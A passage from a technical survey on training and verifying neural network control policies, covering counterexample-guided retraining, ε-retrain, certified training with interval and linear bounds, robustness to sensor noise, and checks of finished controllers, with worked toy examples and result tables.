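| Cartpole: mean number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| Cartpole: mean return | 496 | 477 | 423 |
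| Mountain Car: runs with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Mountain Car: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On Cartpole, about three quarters of the measured gain came from more training and from keeping the policies that verified best, without any counterexamples. The counterexamples may have contributed more than the measured share, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs, compared with 26 in the control, and those runs count only the steps proved safe before that point. With counterexamples, VESPA reached a mean of 85 safe steps after two rounds, while the control needed ten. The verifier did not prove all 200 steps safe in any run.

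On Mountain Car, chance could explain the difference of seven runs, especially since the 60 runs started from only 12 policies.

The drop in Cartpole return is harder to dismiss, because the restarts probably added to it. König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because fine-tuning episodes ended at step 200 while the return counts 500 steps. But the control had the same limit and lost only 19 points, compared with 73 for VESPA.

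VESPA's verifier does not carry over directly to neural networks, whose decision boundaries rarely line up with the sides of a box.

### ε-retrain: restarting from observed failures

Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, restart neural network policies from regions where they failed, but no verifier finds those regions. The environment gives a positive cost whenever the agent does something unsafe, and this signal triggers the following steps:

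1. Take the state just before the violation and draw a box around it, with an interval of width ω for every input.
2. Look for a similar box among those already stored. If there is one, merge the two, and otherwise store the new box.
3. When the episode ends, start the next one from a random state in a random box with probability ε, and from an ordinary starting state with probability 1 − ε.
4. Lower ε as training continues.

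The procedure resembles CROP, from the same group, but CROP uses its boxes to forbid actions. ε-retrain also has a stricter rule for merging. The distance between intervals [l, u] and [l′, u′] is

max(|l − l′|, |u − u′|)

and two boxes merge, in the same way as in CROP, only if this distance is at most β for every input. For navigation, ω was 0.025 and β was 0.03. The intervals [0.100, 0.125] and [0.120, 0.145] are 0.02 apart, so they would merge into [0.100, 0.145].

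Every new interval has width ω, so under this rule a merged interval is never wider than ω + β, or 0.055 here. Including harmless states in a merged box also does less damage than in CROP, because ε-retrain wastes some episodes on them, whereas CROP penalises the agent for actions that may be safe.

For a power grid task, Marzari and colleagues set ω to 0 and stored exact states, because a small change in a grid's state can have a large effect. In the theory, ε decays to 0 so that training does not get stuck with a poor mix of starting states. In the experiments, ε fell linearly from 1 to 0.5 over the first three quarters of training and then stayed there, so about half of the episodes in the last quarter still began in a box.

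### What the policy-improvement bound guarantees

The method comes with a bound adapted from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. Let ψ(π′) be the true expected return of a new policy π′, and let L(π′) be an estimate of it that uses the states visited by the old policy. The original bound is

|ψ(π′) − L(π′)| ≤ 4α²γk / (1 − γ)²

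Here α is an upper bound on the probability that the two policies choose different actions in any state, and k is the largest absolute advantage, the most by which an action can be better or worse than the old policy's average. If the estimate exceeds the old return by more than the right-hand side, the new policy's true return is higher than the old policy's.

With restarts, k becomes (1 − ε)k + εk′, where k′ is the largest absolute advantage on trajectories that begin in the boxes. Since k is the largest absolute advantage over all states, k′ ≤ k. The new bound is therefore never looser than the old one, and it is tighter if k′ < k.

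This guarantee applies to the return under the mixed starting states, so the return from ordinary starting states can fall while the bound holds. It covers safety only as far as the reward includes a penalty for violations. The bound can also be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 4k, so the estimated improvement would have to be about four times the largest advantage. Marzari and colleagues note that the procedure behind the bound does not hold for most practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms, so the case for ε-retrain has to come from experiments.

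### How well ε-retrain worked

Marzari and colleagues tested PPO, TRPO and the Lagrangian version of each, with and without ε-retrain, on four tasks. They ran each of these eight methods 50 times per task, for 1,600 runs in total. In two of the tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, simulated legged robots earn reward for running forward but have to respect a speed limit. The other two tasks are managing a small power grid and steering a wheeled robot to its goal.

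For the Lagrangian methods, they measured the share of training steps during which the agent violated its constraint:

| Task | Lagrangian PPO | With ε-retrain | Lagrangian TRPO | With ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Power grid | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Navigation | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The improvement is large on the two running tasks and small on navigation. On the power grid, ε-retrain made violations more common with both algorithms. Marzari and colleagues explain that restarting while the grid is unstable leads to more violations, although the agents eventually learned to manage the grid better than those without restarts. Some penalties are also unavoidable in this task, because transmitting power always loses energy.

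By the end of training, all the Lagrangian methods met their cost limits. On the running tasks, the versions without ε-retrain finished with higher returns, probably because they had explored more while exceeding the limits. So the main benefit of ε-retrain on those tasks is safety during training, which matters little if all training happens in a simulator. On navigation, the agents with ε-retrain performed better at a similar cost.

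A verifier came in only after training. Marzari and colleagues chose three boxes collected during the navigation runs and measured how much of each box would lead the finished policy to collide. The postcondition was that the robot must stay below the lowest speeds that would cause a collision. These are the average violation rates, in percent:

| Method | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
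| PPO | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.59 |
| PPO with ε-retrain | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| TRPO | 0.015 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| TRPO with ε-retrain | 0.014 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Lagrangian PPO with ε-retrain | 0.006 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.00005 | 0.012 | 0.58 |
| Lagrangian TRPO with ε-retrain | 0.0004 | 0.007 | 0.46 |

ε-retrain had the lower rate in ten of the twelve comparisons. It did worse with TRPO on the third box, where the rate rose from 0.8 to 1 percent, and with Lagrangian TRPO on the first, where both rates are tiny. The table gives no spread between runs, so it is unclear which differences exceed chance.

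The test also favors ε-retrain because the boxes came from ε-retrain's training runs. The tool may have been CountingProVe, which comes from the paper cited for the tool. If so, the smallest figures are hard to trust, because CountingProVe is unreliable at such low rates.

Finally, Marzari and colleagues transferred two TRPO policies to a real Turtlebot3 and tested them in several awkward situations. The policy trained with ε-retrain took longer, safer routes, while the other drove straight into a collision. This was only a demonstration, and they report no success rates.

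These results support restarting from regions where a policy has failed. They are not evidence that feeding a verifier's results back into training helps, because the verifier did not influence the training. VESPA's comparison tests whether such feedback helps, but only for decision trees.

### How the loop can fail

A counterexample is a single point, so correcting it may leave nearly all of the failing region in place. For example, the toy policy with b = 0.1 needs b > 0.2 to satisfy the property. Suppose the verifier always returns a failing point with d halfway between b and 0.2, and training raises b only just enough to correct it. The first counterexample is at d = 0.15, the next is at about 0.175, and the remaining gap halves every round. After ten rounds b is within 0.0001 of 0.2, but the property is still false, and further rounds will never make it true.

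Requiring a margin fixes this particular problem. If training must reach a margin of 0.01 at every counterexample, b rises to 0.16, then 0.19, then 0.205, and the loop ends after three rounds. It would end after one round if the verifier returned the worst point, at d = 0.2, instead of any failing point.

There is no such assurance for larger networks, because the network may still be too small to satisfy the property, two properties may conflict, or training may not find the right weights. Deshmukh and colleagues sensibly stop after a set number of rounds and report failure. The algorithm of Hu and colleagues has no limit on rounds, so it could run forever.

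Correcting one failure can also cause another. Suppose the toy robot must also drive forward when d and g are both at least 0.5, which requires b < 0.5. An update that raises b from 0.1 to 0.6 corrects every failure near obstacles but makes the robot turn away from open space. A developer should keep old counterexamples, check every property in every round, and reject updates that make the verified result worse, as VESPA does.

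Restarts are also difficult in practice because they need a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Placing a real robot at full speed a few centimeters from a wall thousands of times is impractical. For failures that happened during training, the program can save the full simulator state. A verifier's counterexample to a step-wise property has no saved state, only the policy's inputs, such as a list of laser readings. Those readings do not specify where the robot and the obstacles are, and there may be no room that produces them. Someone has to construct a matching scene or give up on that counterexample.

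One way to avoid this is to train on the failing input directly. For a counterexample x with margin m(x), the program can add max(0, δ − m(x)) to the loss, which pushes the margin up to δ without running an episode. Some methods for repairing a finished network work similarly. But the added loss covers only the inputs on the list. Certified training, which Li and colleagues present alongside counterexample-guided synthesis, instead uses a bound that covers the whole box.

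## Putting the verifier's bounds into the training loss

Certified training adds the verifier's lower bound on the margin to the training loss, so it works on the whole box instead of on single counterexamples. The verifier computes interval and linear bounds with ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so the automatic differentiation already used in training can also compute how a small change in each weight would affect the bound.

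Let lb(θ) be the proved lower bound on the margin over a box when the network has weights θ. Li and colleagues use the loss max(0, −lb(θ)), which is positive as long as the bound is negative. This loss is also 0 when the bound is exactly 0, where the property is still unproved, so it is safer to aim for a small positive target δ. Combined with PPO, the loss is

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + κ · average over i of max(0, δ − lbᵢ(θ))

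Here i indexes the boxes and κ weights the new term. If a property forbids action k, lb is the largest of the lower bounds on the differences yᵢ − yₖ.

Unlike the sampled violation rate, the bound has a slope almost everywhere that training can follow.

### What a loose bound does to the policy

Suppose training can change only the bias b of the toy policy, and that a higher b costs some reward. If κ is large enough, b rises until the bound reaches δ and then stops. The true requirement is b > 0.2, but the stopping point depends on the bound. With δ = 0.01:

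| Bound in the loss | Lower bound on the margin | b after training | States where the robot drives forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | b − 1 | 1.01 | 0% |
| Linear relaxation, no split | b − 0.6 | 0.61 | 7.6% |
| Linear relaxation, split at g = 0 | b − 0.2 | 0.21 | 31.2% |

The last column is a share of all states with d from 0 to 1 and g from −1 to 1. At d = 0.8 and g = 1, the way is clear and the goal lies straight ahead. The margin of "turn" over "forward" there is b − 0.8, so a policy with b = 0.21 drives forward. With b = 1, the margin is 0.2 and the robot turns away, although the property doesn't require it to.

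This is over-regularisation, where the loss restricts the policy more than the property requires and the return suffers. The interval bound is an extreme case, because it can prove the property only for a robot that never moves forward. Shrinking the other weights does not help. If both ReLU inputs are multiplied by w, the interval bound proves the property only when b > w, and a policy with b > w still never moves forward.

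Splitting the box removes the problem here. Li and colleagues keep a list of regions that together cover the box, and they train on each region's bound. When training fails to push a region's bound above 0, they split it into smaller regions, which have tighter bounds. They can also add a loss on counterexamples, which are easier to find in small regions.

### Growing the box and the weight

If the full penalty applies from the first step, a policy may learn to ignore its inputs before it learns the task. Most methods therefore begin with ordinary training and gradually enlarge the region.

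If the toy policy's box is shrunk around its center (d = 0.1, g = 0) to a fraction s of its size in both directions, the interval bound is b − s, so the bias that training must reach rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the box grows. The schedule postpones over-regularisation but does not prevent it. However, a developer can see where it starts by watching the return as s increases, and can split the box once the return begins to fall.

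Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues presented RADIAL-RL, which bounds the effect of noise in the observations, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020). For Atari games, they trained a deep Q-network for six million steps without bounds and then for 4.5 million steps with them. Over the first four million steps with bounds, they increased the noise the bounds covered from 0 to 1/255 of each pixel's range. They kept the loss weights fixed, with 80 percent on the ordinary loss and 20 percent on the loss computed from the bounds. For PPO, they weighted the two losses equally.

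In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) trained a policy for a walking robot over a million steps, raising both the radius and the weight linearly from 0 between steps 100,000 and 600,000. For some image classifiers, they adjusted the radius after each epoch, multiplying it by 1.25 if the network was provably correct on at least 80 percent of a set of test images and by 0.8 otherwise. A similar rule for a policy could use the share of regions with a positive bound.

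Computing the bounds also adds to training time. On the ProcGen video games, Oikarinen and colleagues took about eight hours to train each agent with interval bounds and four without them.

### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

The tightest bound gave the best result on the toy policy, but image classifiers trained on interval bounds, the loosest kind, have often had stronger guarantees than those trained on tighter relaxations.

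One explanation is that training changes the network in ways that make the bound tighter. This can't happen if training changes only b, so suppose it can change the toy policy's other weights too. It might produce a constant score of 0.1 for "turn" and a score of ReLU(d + g − 1.2) for "forward". Inside the box, d + g − 1.2 is at most 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 and plain intervals prove a margin of 0.1. At d = 0.8, g = 1, "forward" scores 0.6 and the robot drives forward. Intervals are exact for this network on this box, so training on a tighter bound would gain nothing.

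Tight bounds can also be harder to optimise. A common rule for linear relaxation sets the slope of the lower line to 1 if a neuron's interval extends further above 0 than below it, and to 0 otherwise. In the original toy policy, add a small bias c to the first neuron, so that its input is g − d + c. The slope switches from 0 to 1 as c passes 0.1, and the lower bound drops suddenly from b − 1 to b − 1.1. The gradient does not reflect this jump. The interval bound stays at b − 1 throughout. Even where a linear bound is smooth, it contains ratios such as u/(u − l), which depend on the weights of all earlier layers. The loss can therefore curve sharply, and a step along the gradient can overshoot.

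Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning when they trained the same Q-networks with intervals and with CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with linear relaxation:

| Game | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | Intervals, attacked | CROWN-IBP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.2 | 34.0 | 29.1 | 25.8 |
| RoadRunner | 44,495 | 35,240 | 23,820 | 18,315 |

The attack could change each pixel by 5/255. CROWN-IBP was slightly better on Freeway without an attack and worse in the other three comparisons. The two tied on Pong. However, an older method that worked with tighter bounds scored 0 on BankHeist when it used interval bounds, so the result also depends on the rest of the loss.

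Training on bounds for a small region does not necessarily make larger regions easy to analyse. Albool and Shoukry compared image classifiers trained on interval bounds with others whose layers could stretch their inputs only by a limited amount, measuring how much of a target set of inputs their tool could certify. Among networks with four layers of 100 neurons, the tool certified 16 percent of the set for the interval-trained classifier on traffic signs and 43 percent for the other. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figures were 25 and 65 percent. The test regions had about eight times the largest radius used in interval training, which probably explains much of the gap. On handwritten digits, where the training radius was larger, the interval-trained network did slightly better, with 70 percent against 63.

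### Policies trained against sensor noise

Most certified training in reinforcement learning aims to make policies robust to noise rather than to enforce properties such as "do not drive into an obstacle". The precondition is a small box around a state that the agent has visited, and the postcondition is that its action stays the same or nearly the same throughout the box. A policy can satisfy this and still drive into a wall, because the postcondition restricts only how much the action changes.

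Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary may replace the state s that the agent observes with any state in a set B(s), but the environment continues from the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that the loss of value is at most

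2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R_max · D

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest change in the action probabilities that the adversary can cause, measured by total variation distance. With γ = 0.99, the factor before D is about 19,800 times R_max. Two returns can never differ by more than 200 times R_max, so the theorem is informative only if D is below about 1 percent. It justifies penalising changes in the action but does not give a useful guarantee for most policies.

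For PPO with continuous actions, they add a penalty on the largest change in the mean action μ within B(s):

½ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The matrix Σ describes the random noise that PPO adds to its actions, so a change counts for more when that noise is small. Ordinary gradient ascent from s can't find the maximum because the gradient at s is 0. SA-PPO instead uses linear relaxation to compute an upper bound on the maximum, and training reduces that bound. A variant searches for the maximum using gradient steps plus random noise, but this does not give a proven upper bound.

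In the reported experiments, the variant without bounds withstood the strongest attack better on all three simulated robots. On Humanoid, for example, its return under that attack was 6,074, against 4,690 for the variant with bounds. These results come from one agent per method and robot. They suggest that a good search can be enough to make a policy robust, although it does not produce a certificate.

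Bounds helped more on Atari, where the method is called SA-DQN. In RoadRunner, the agent trained with bounds scored about 44,700 under attack, while the one trained with gradient search scored 20,400. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also measured the share of steps at which they could prove that noise would not change the action. For agents trained with bounds, this share was 100 percent in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 percent in BankHeist and 47.5 percent in RoadRunner, compared with 0 in all four games for agents trained with gradient search.

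RADIAL-RL tries to avoid penalising differences that do not matter. For a deep Q-network with chosen action a, it penalises every other action y by

Q_diff · max(0, upper limit of Q(y) − lower limit of Q(a) + 0.5 · Q_diff)

where Q_diff is how much better a looks than y without noise. Suppose three actions have values of 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0, and noise can move each value by 0.6. The second action can overtake the first by as much as 1.0, but choosing it would cost little, so its penalty is only 0.22. The worst action can never overtake the first, but its highest value comes within 0.8, less than the required gap of 1.0. It receives the larger penalty, 0.4. SA-DQN, by contrast, requires the same gap of 1 everywhere, which forces the network to exaggerate small differences between actions.

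For PPO, RADIAL-RL replaces each action's probability with its worst value in the box, which is the lowest probability for actions that turned out better than expected and the highest for those that turned out worse. The resulting loss is an upper bound on PPO's ordinary loss under noise, so it ties the bounds directly to the reward.

The experiments also include cases of over-regularisation. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the required gap from 0.5 to 0.75 times Q_diff, the RoadRunner score fell from 44,495 to 4,870 and stayed at exactly 4,870 under every attack strength they tried. On Freeway, a policy trained with an alternative loss scored 21.75 with and without attacks, compared with 33.9 for ordinary training, and the verifier certified every action. A policy that ignores the picture would produce the same pattern, so a certification rate of 100 percent is hard to interpret without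 also knowing the return.

The certificates also cover only noise within the box. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that ordinary agents withstood changes in brightness, contrast and rotation better than agents trained with RADIAL-RL or with SA-DDQN, a relative of SA-DQN. Such changes alter many pixels at once and can easily fall outside a box that allows each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

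### Bounds over several steps

A guarantee about one action does not show how much reward an agent keeps, because a changed action leads to a different state. CAROL, introduced by Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, extends the bounds over several steps. It learns a model of the environment during training and passes intervals through the policy and the model in turn. (Abstract interpretation is the general name for running a program on sets of values instead of single values.)

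Their worked example starts at state 1, and the observation may be off by 0.5. The policy sets the action equal to the observation. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus random noise that averages 0.

1. The observation and the action lie in [0.5, 1.5].
2. The first reward and the next state lie in [1.5, 2.5].
3. The second observation and action lie in [1, 3].
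4. The second reward lies in [2.5, 5.5], so the total lies in [4, 8].

Without an adversary the expected total reward is 6, so the adversary can reduce it by at most 2. CAROL constrains this gap between the ordinary and worst-case reward. It adds λ(gap − Δ) to the policy loss, where Δ is the allowed gap, and adjusts λ as Lagrangian PPO does for costs.

Intervals are exact in this example because a larger observation always leads to larger values later. They are much too wide when a policy corrects errors. Suppose the action is the negative of the observation, so that it cancels the state. The next state then depends only on the observation error and always lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. But intervals treat the state and the action as unrelated, so if the state's interval has width w, the next one has width 2w + 1. Starting from a known state, the widths are 1, 3, 7 and so on, reaching 1,023 after ten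 steps, although the true width is still 1.

Training on such a bound rewards a policy for not correcting errors. If the action is −k times the observation, the width grows from w to (1 + k)w + k, so the loss falls as k approaches 0, where the policy makes no corrections.

CAROL's certificates weaken in a similar way. They became poor at 10 steps for Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, and at 20 steps for HalfCheetah, whose episodes normally last 1,000 steps. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri trained with noise of 0.05 to 0.075 but computed these certificates for noise of only 1/255, or about 0.004. They attribute the weakening to both the accumulated effect of the attacks and the looseness of the bounds.

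The learned model also weakens the guarantee, which subtracts (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T) · C to account for model error. Here T is the number of steps, δ_E is the probability that the model's error exceeds its measured limit, and C is a constant. In the experiments δ_E was 0.1, so the subtracted term is 65 percent of C at 10 steps and 88 percent at 20. A more accurate model could therefore improve the guarantee as much as a tighter bound would.

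Zonotopes avoid the loss of information in the example. A zonotope describes a set as a center plus several directions, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. If the state is 1.5 + 0.5p and the observation error is 0.5q, the canceling action is −1.5 − 0.5p − 0.5q. Adding it to the state leaves exactly −0.5q. Kaulen and colleagues report that CORA, one of the competition's verifiers, can train robust networks by passing batches of zonotopes through them on a graphics processor. Set-based reinforcement learning applies this idea to policies. It still has to approximate the ReLUs, so errors can build up over many steps, but linear corrections like the one above add no error.

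### What the bounds cost in return

The table compares ordinary training with training on bounds. "Attacked" means an adversary chose the noise. Returns are comparable only within a row, because the attacks and the amount of training differ between rows.

| Method | Task | Ordinary | With bounds | Ordinary, attacked | With bounds, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | Hopper | 3,168 | 3,704 | 734 | 1,224 |
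| SA-PPO | Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,487 | 914 | 2,076 |
| SA-PPO | Humanoid | 5,271 | 6,401 | 884 | 4,690 |
| SA-DQN | Freeway | 34.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| SA-DQN | BankHeist | 1,308 | 1,235 | 56 | 1,232 |
| RADIAL-PPO | Hopper | 2,741 | 3,738 | 1,524 | 3,252 |
| RADIAL-PPO | Walker2d | 3,635 | 5,252 | 1,283 | 4,475 |
| RADIAL-PPO | HalfCheetah | 5,566 | 4,724 | 1,484 | 4,009 |
| CAROL | Hopper | 3,246 | 3,290 | 2,874 | 3,201 |
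| CAROL | Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,784 | 3,617 | 3,774 |
| CAROL | HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 5,822 | 2,315 | 3,962 |
| CAROL | Ant | 4,052 | 5,697 | 406 | 5,362 |

Training with bounds improved the return under attack in every row. Without an attack, the clear losses were 12 percent on Freeway, 6 percent on BankHeist, and 15 and 24 percent on HalfCheetah, while several other returns rose, by as much as 44 percent. A penalty on abrupt changes in the action may make training more stable, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a robust objective can help on tasks with many state variables, such as Humanoid, which has 376.

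Some of the gains may also come from weak baselines. Ordinary PPO reached 4,620 on Walker2d in the SA-PPO experiments but only 3,635 in the RADIAL-PPO experiments, which used about twice as many training steps. RADIAL-PPO's gain on Walker2d shrinks from 44 to 14 percent when measured against the stronger baseline.

On HalfCheetah, adding the bounds to the loss helps only when the sensor noise is strong. At half the noise level used for training, ordinary PPO scored 5,179 and RADIAL-PPO scored 4,480. At the full level, ordinary PPO's score fell sharply and RADIAL-PPO scored higher.

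The ProcGen results show that the drop in return can also depend on which levels the developer tests on. On the training levels, RADIAL-PPO agents that always took their most probable action lost 7 percent of their return on Fruitbot, 14 percent on CoinRun and 24 percent on Jumper. On levels they had not seen, they lost nothing on Fruitbot or CoinRun and 9 percent on Jumper. When the agents sampled their actions instead, they lost 5 to 11 percent on the unseen levels.

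### Controllers trained with bounds in 2026

Much of the recent progress concerns controllers for systems with known equations of motion. For these systems, the verifier can bound the policy and the dynamics together, without the added error of a learned dynamics model.

Li and colleagues report one direct comparison with counterexample training, on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify. They argue that this is because the training loss closely resembles the condition that the verifier must later prove, whereas counterexample training can produce a correct controller whose bounds remain loose. The comparison measures only verification time, not whether the controller flies as well. These methods train on a stability condition, so there is no return to compare.

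Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Their target property is contraction, which means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially:

distance at time t ≤ e^(−ct) · distance at the start

The distance uses a metric that a second network learns alongside the controller. CROWN bounds the contraction condition over a whole region, and a loss of 0 or less proves that the condition holds there. Training took less than ten minutes, not counting compile time.

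They tightened the bounds partly by rewriting the condition. Two equivalent formulas can have different bounds if a variable appears in them more than once. In their small example, the standard formula gives [−5.75, 1.5], which doesn't determine the sign, while the rewritten formula gives [−5, 0], which proves the condition. Rewriting requires no extra splitting, and it relaxes the requirement on the controller just as splitting did for the toy policy.

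Checking the condition for ten variables then requires 1,024 corner cases, instead of the more than 10³⁰ a direct approach would require. The number of corner cases still doubles with each added variable. The guarantee also applies only while both trajectories, and a shortest path between them, stay inside the region, which contraction alone does not ensure. Like the other quadrotor controller, this one has no reward, so the method does not show how much the certificate would reduce a reinforcement learning agent's reward.

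BernBRS brings bounds back into PPO. Its main purpose is backward reachability, finding the starting states that lead to a given outcome, and it uses networks whose activation functions are polynomials that are easy to bound. Albool and Shoukry trained a HalfCheetah controller with this loss:

L = L_PPO + λ · average of (upper limit − lower limit)²

The average is over the six actions and the states in each training batch. Intervals give the limits on each mean action within a box around the observed state. The box's final radius was 0.05 in standardized units, and the final λ was 3. According to the computed bounds, noise of that size could move an action by about 0.05 in either direction after training, on a scale from −1 to 1.

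The controller reached a return of 4,339 ± 386 over ten test episodes. Albool and Shoukry trained it with a single random seed, after a sweep of 19 runs to choose the learning rate and λ, and they don't report a return for the same controller trained without the penalty. The ordinary PPO policy in the RADIAL experiments reached 5,566, but it used a different network and trained for about four times as many steps. The result shows that a policy can learn to run with this penalty, but not how much the penalty reduced its return.

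The margin loss becomes 0 once the bound reaches its target, whereas the width loss stays positive until every action is constant, and only the PPO term counteracts it. The width loss also has no connection to safety. In the toy policy, the interval for the score of "turn" is [b, b + 1] and the interval for "forward" is [0, 1]. Both have width 1 whatever b is, so the width loss would never correct an unsafe bias. The HalfCheetah controller fell in 8 of 50 test runs of 1,000 steps each. To discourage falls directly, the loss would need a margin related to falling, such as one based on a limit on the robot's pitch a few steps later. That would require bounds on the robot's motion as well as its actions.

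## Verifying the finished policy and judging what the result covers

When training ends, the verification results collected along the way mostly describe older versions of the policy. Even a full proof that a late checkpoint has a property does not show that the finished policy has it, because further training can change the policy's behavior. Amir and colleagues trained robot navigation policies with three algorithms, using 52 random seeds for each, and saved five versions of each policy at different stages of training. They then checked whether each version could make the robot turn in circles forever. They found cases in which a policy could not do this at one stage but could after more training. There were 21 such cases with DDQN (a variant of the deep Q-network), 10 with Reinforce (a basic policy-gradient method), and one with PPO.

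Every training signal other than the bound from certified training needs a separate check. Certified training comes closest to needing none, because if a program recomputes its bound on the final weights and the result is positive, that proves the property for that box.

### The final check

A deployed policy includes the software around the network, which usually rescales the sensor readings before the network receives them and clips the actions afterwards. A mistake in handling these steps can make a correct proof useless. Suppose the toy robot's sensor measures up to 3.5 m and the software divides each reading by 3.5. A developer exports the network with this division included but still writes the box as d from 0 to 0.2. Because d is now in metres, the box covers scaled readings only up to 0.057 instead of the intended 0.2. A verifier therefore proves the property for b = 0.1, although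 this policy drives toward obstacles on much of the intended box.

A sensible order of work is:

1. Stop all updates, including those to the running averages that many training programs use to rescale observations.
2. Add the rescaling and clipping to the exported network as extra layers. Rescaling is linear, and ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1 clips an action u to the range from −1 to 1 exactly.
3. Run the exported network and the deployed software on a few thousand logged inputs and confirm that they choose the same actions.
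4. Run a complete verifier, with a long time limit, on every property used in training. Require a margin large enough to survive rounding.
5. Repeat this for properties and regions that played no part in training.
6. Replay every counterexample in the deployed software.
7. Report how many properties the verifier proved, refuted and left undecided, with the exact box and time limit for each.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a spacecraft controller prepared as in step 2, with its pre- and post-processing built in as linear layers. The controller limits its actions with the smooth function tanh instead of hard clipping. Because the two functions differ, a proof about the controller with tanh does not cover the same controller with clipping, or vice versa.

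The extra properties in step 5 work like test data. A developer who uses them to adjust the training has to write new ones for the next check.

### Satisfying the signal without the aim

Training on a box tends to push the violations just outside it. For example, training of the toy policy might stop at b = 0.21, just above what the property requires. The violation rate is then 0 for distances up to 0.2, but on the neighboring strip, from 0.2 to 0.25, the policy drives forward on 31.6 percent of the inputs. This may be harmless, or it may show that the original threshold left too little safety margin, but the developer will not see it without checking the strip.

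Violations can also survive because the training program didn't search where they occur. Amir and colleagues checked 780 policies against three collision properties. Of the 2,340 combinations, the complete verifier found violations in 2,126 and a gradient attack found them in only 1,421, so the attack alone would have missed a third of the failures. Gradient search came much closer to the verifier in the pendulum experiments described earlier. Its reliability probably depends on the policy and on how thorough the search is, which is a reason to run the verifier at least once.

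The third problem is a policy that becomes safe by doing less. A robot may stand still, or it may keep moving without getting anywhere. Amir and colleagues looked for loops in which the robot turns left, then right, then left again. Its laser beams are 30 degrees apart and each turn is 30 degrees, so a turn shifts six of the seven readings by one position. This let them link consecutive decisions without a map of the room. After one turn each way, the readings are the same as before, so a deterministic policy repeats the two turns forever.

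They found such a loop in 619 of the 780 policies, although every policy had reached the goal in at least 96 percent of training episodes. Checking for full circles was harder because a full circle takes 12 turns, so the check needs 12 copies of the network. About 10 percent of all queries reached the 12-hour limit, and all of these were checks for full circles.

They also measured excessive caution by finding the shortest distance to an obstacle ahead at which the policy still drives forward. A binary search between 0.18 and 1 m finds this distance to the nearest centimeter in about seven queries. Policies that need a lot of clearance may never reach a goal close to an obstacle.

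Any policy trained on safety signals should therefore be checked against at least one property that requires it to act, such as the rule that the toy robot must drive forward in open space.

### What a step-wise proof leaves out

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at speed 1 and can brake at a rate of 1. The property requires it to brake whenever the wall is within 0.2. A policy that cruises until the wall is 0.2 away and then brakes satisfies the property at every step. But stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, which is 0.5 here, so the robot hits the wall at a speed of about 0.77.

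No action at d = 0.2 would have prevented this crash, because the robot was already moving too fast. A better precondition would cover every state in which d is at most v²/2 plus the distance traveled in one step. To write it, the designer has to work out by hand how the robot moves, which is the closed-loop reasoning that the step-wise check leaves out. The threshold for the Turtlebot3 came from a measurement at top speed for the same reason.

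Conversely, a violated property may not matter if the policy never reaches the states where it fails. The toy policy with b = 0.1 fails in part of its box, but if it runs in a corridor whose only wall is at the far end and stops at a goal 0.3 in front of that wall, it never enters the box.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) report a comparable case with trained policies in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. One of their spacecraft docking controllers was unsafe in 4.4 percent of 1,000 test runs that started on a circle 130 m from the target. Yet they proved that the same controller, unmodified, is safe from every state in the starting region they wanted to certify.

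### Following all reachable states

To prove a closed-loop property, a tool needs a model of how the environment responds to each action. Suppose a robot drives toward a wall and covers u = 0.5(d − 0.2) in each step. Its next distance is then

d′ = d − u = 0.5d + 0.1

and it starts somewhere between 0.2 and 1.

Reachability analysis computes where the policy and the model take the whole set of starting states. After one step, the distance lies between 0.2 and 0.6. This range is inside the starting set, so every later set is too, and the robot never gets closer than 0.2 however long it drives. Without such containment, the proof covers only the steps the tool has computed.

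Plain intervals fail even here. They put u between 0 and 0.4 but ignore its connection to d, so the computed range for the next distance is −0.2 to 1, which includes a collision. Better tools track how u and d are related. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the dynamics (polynomials plus an interval for the remaining error). It also splits the starting set.

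The computed set includes states the system cannot reach, so overlap with the unsafe states does not prove that the system can crash. CORA therefore simulates random runs first. If one breaks the property, CORA confirms that run with reachability analysis.

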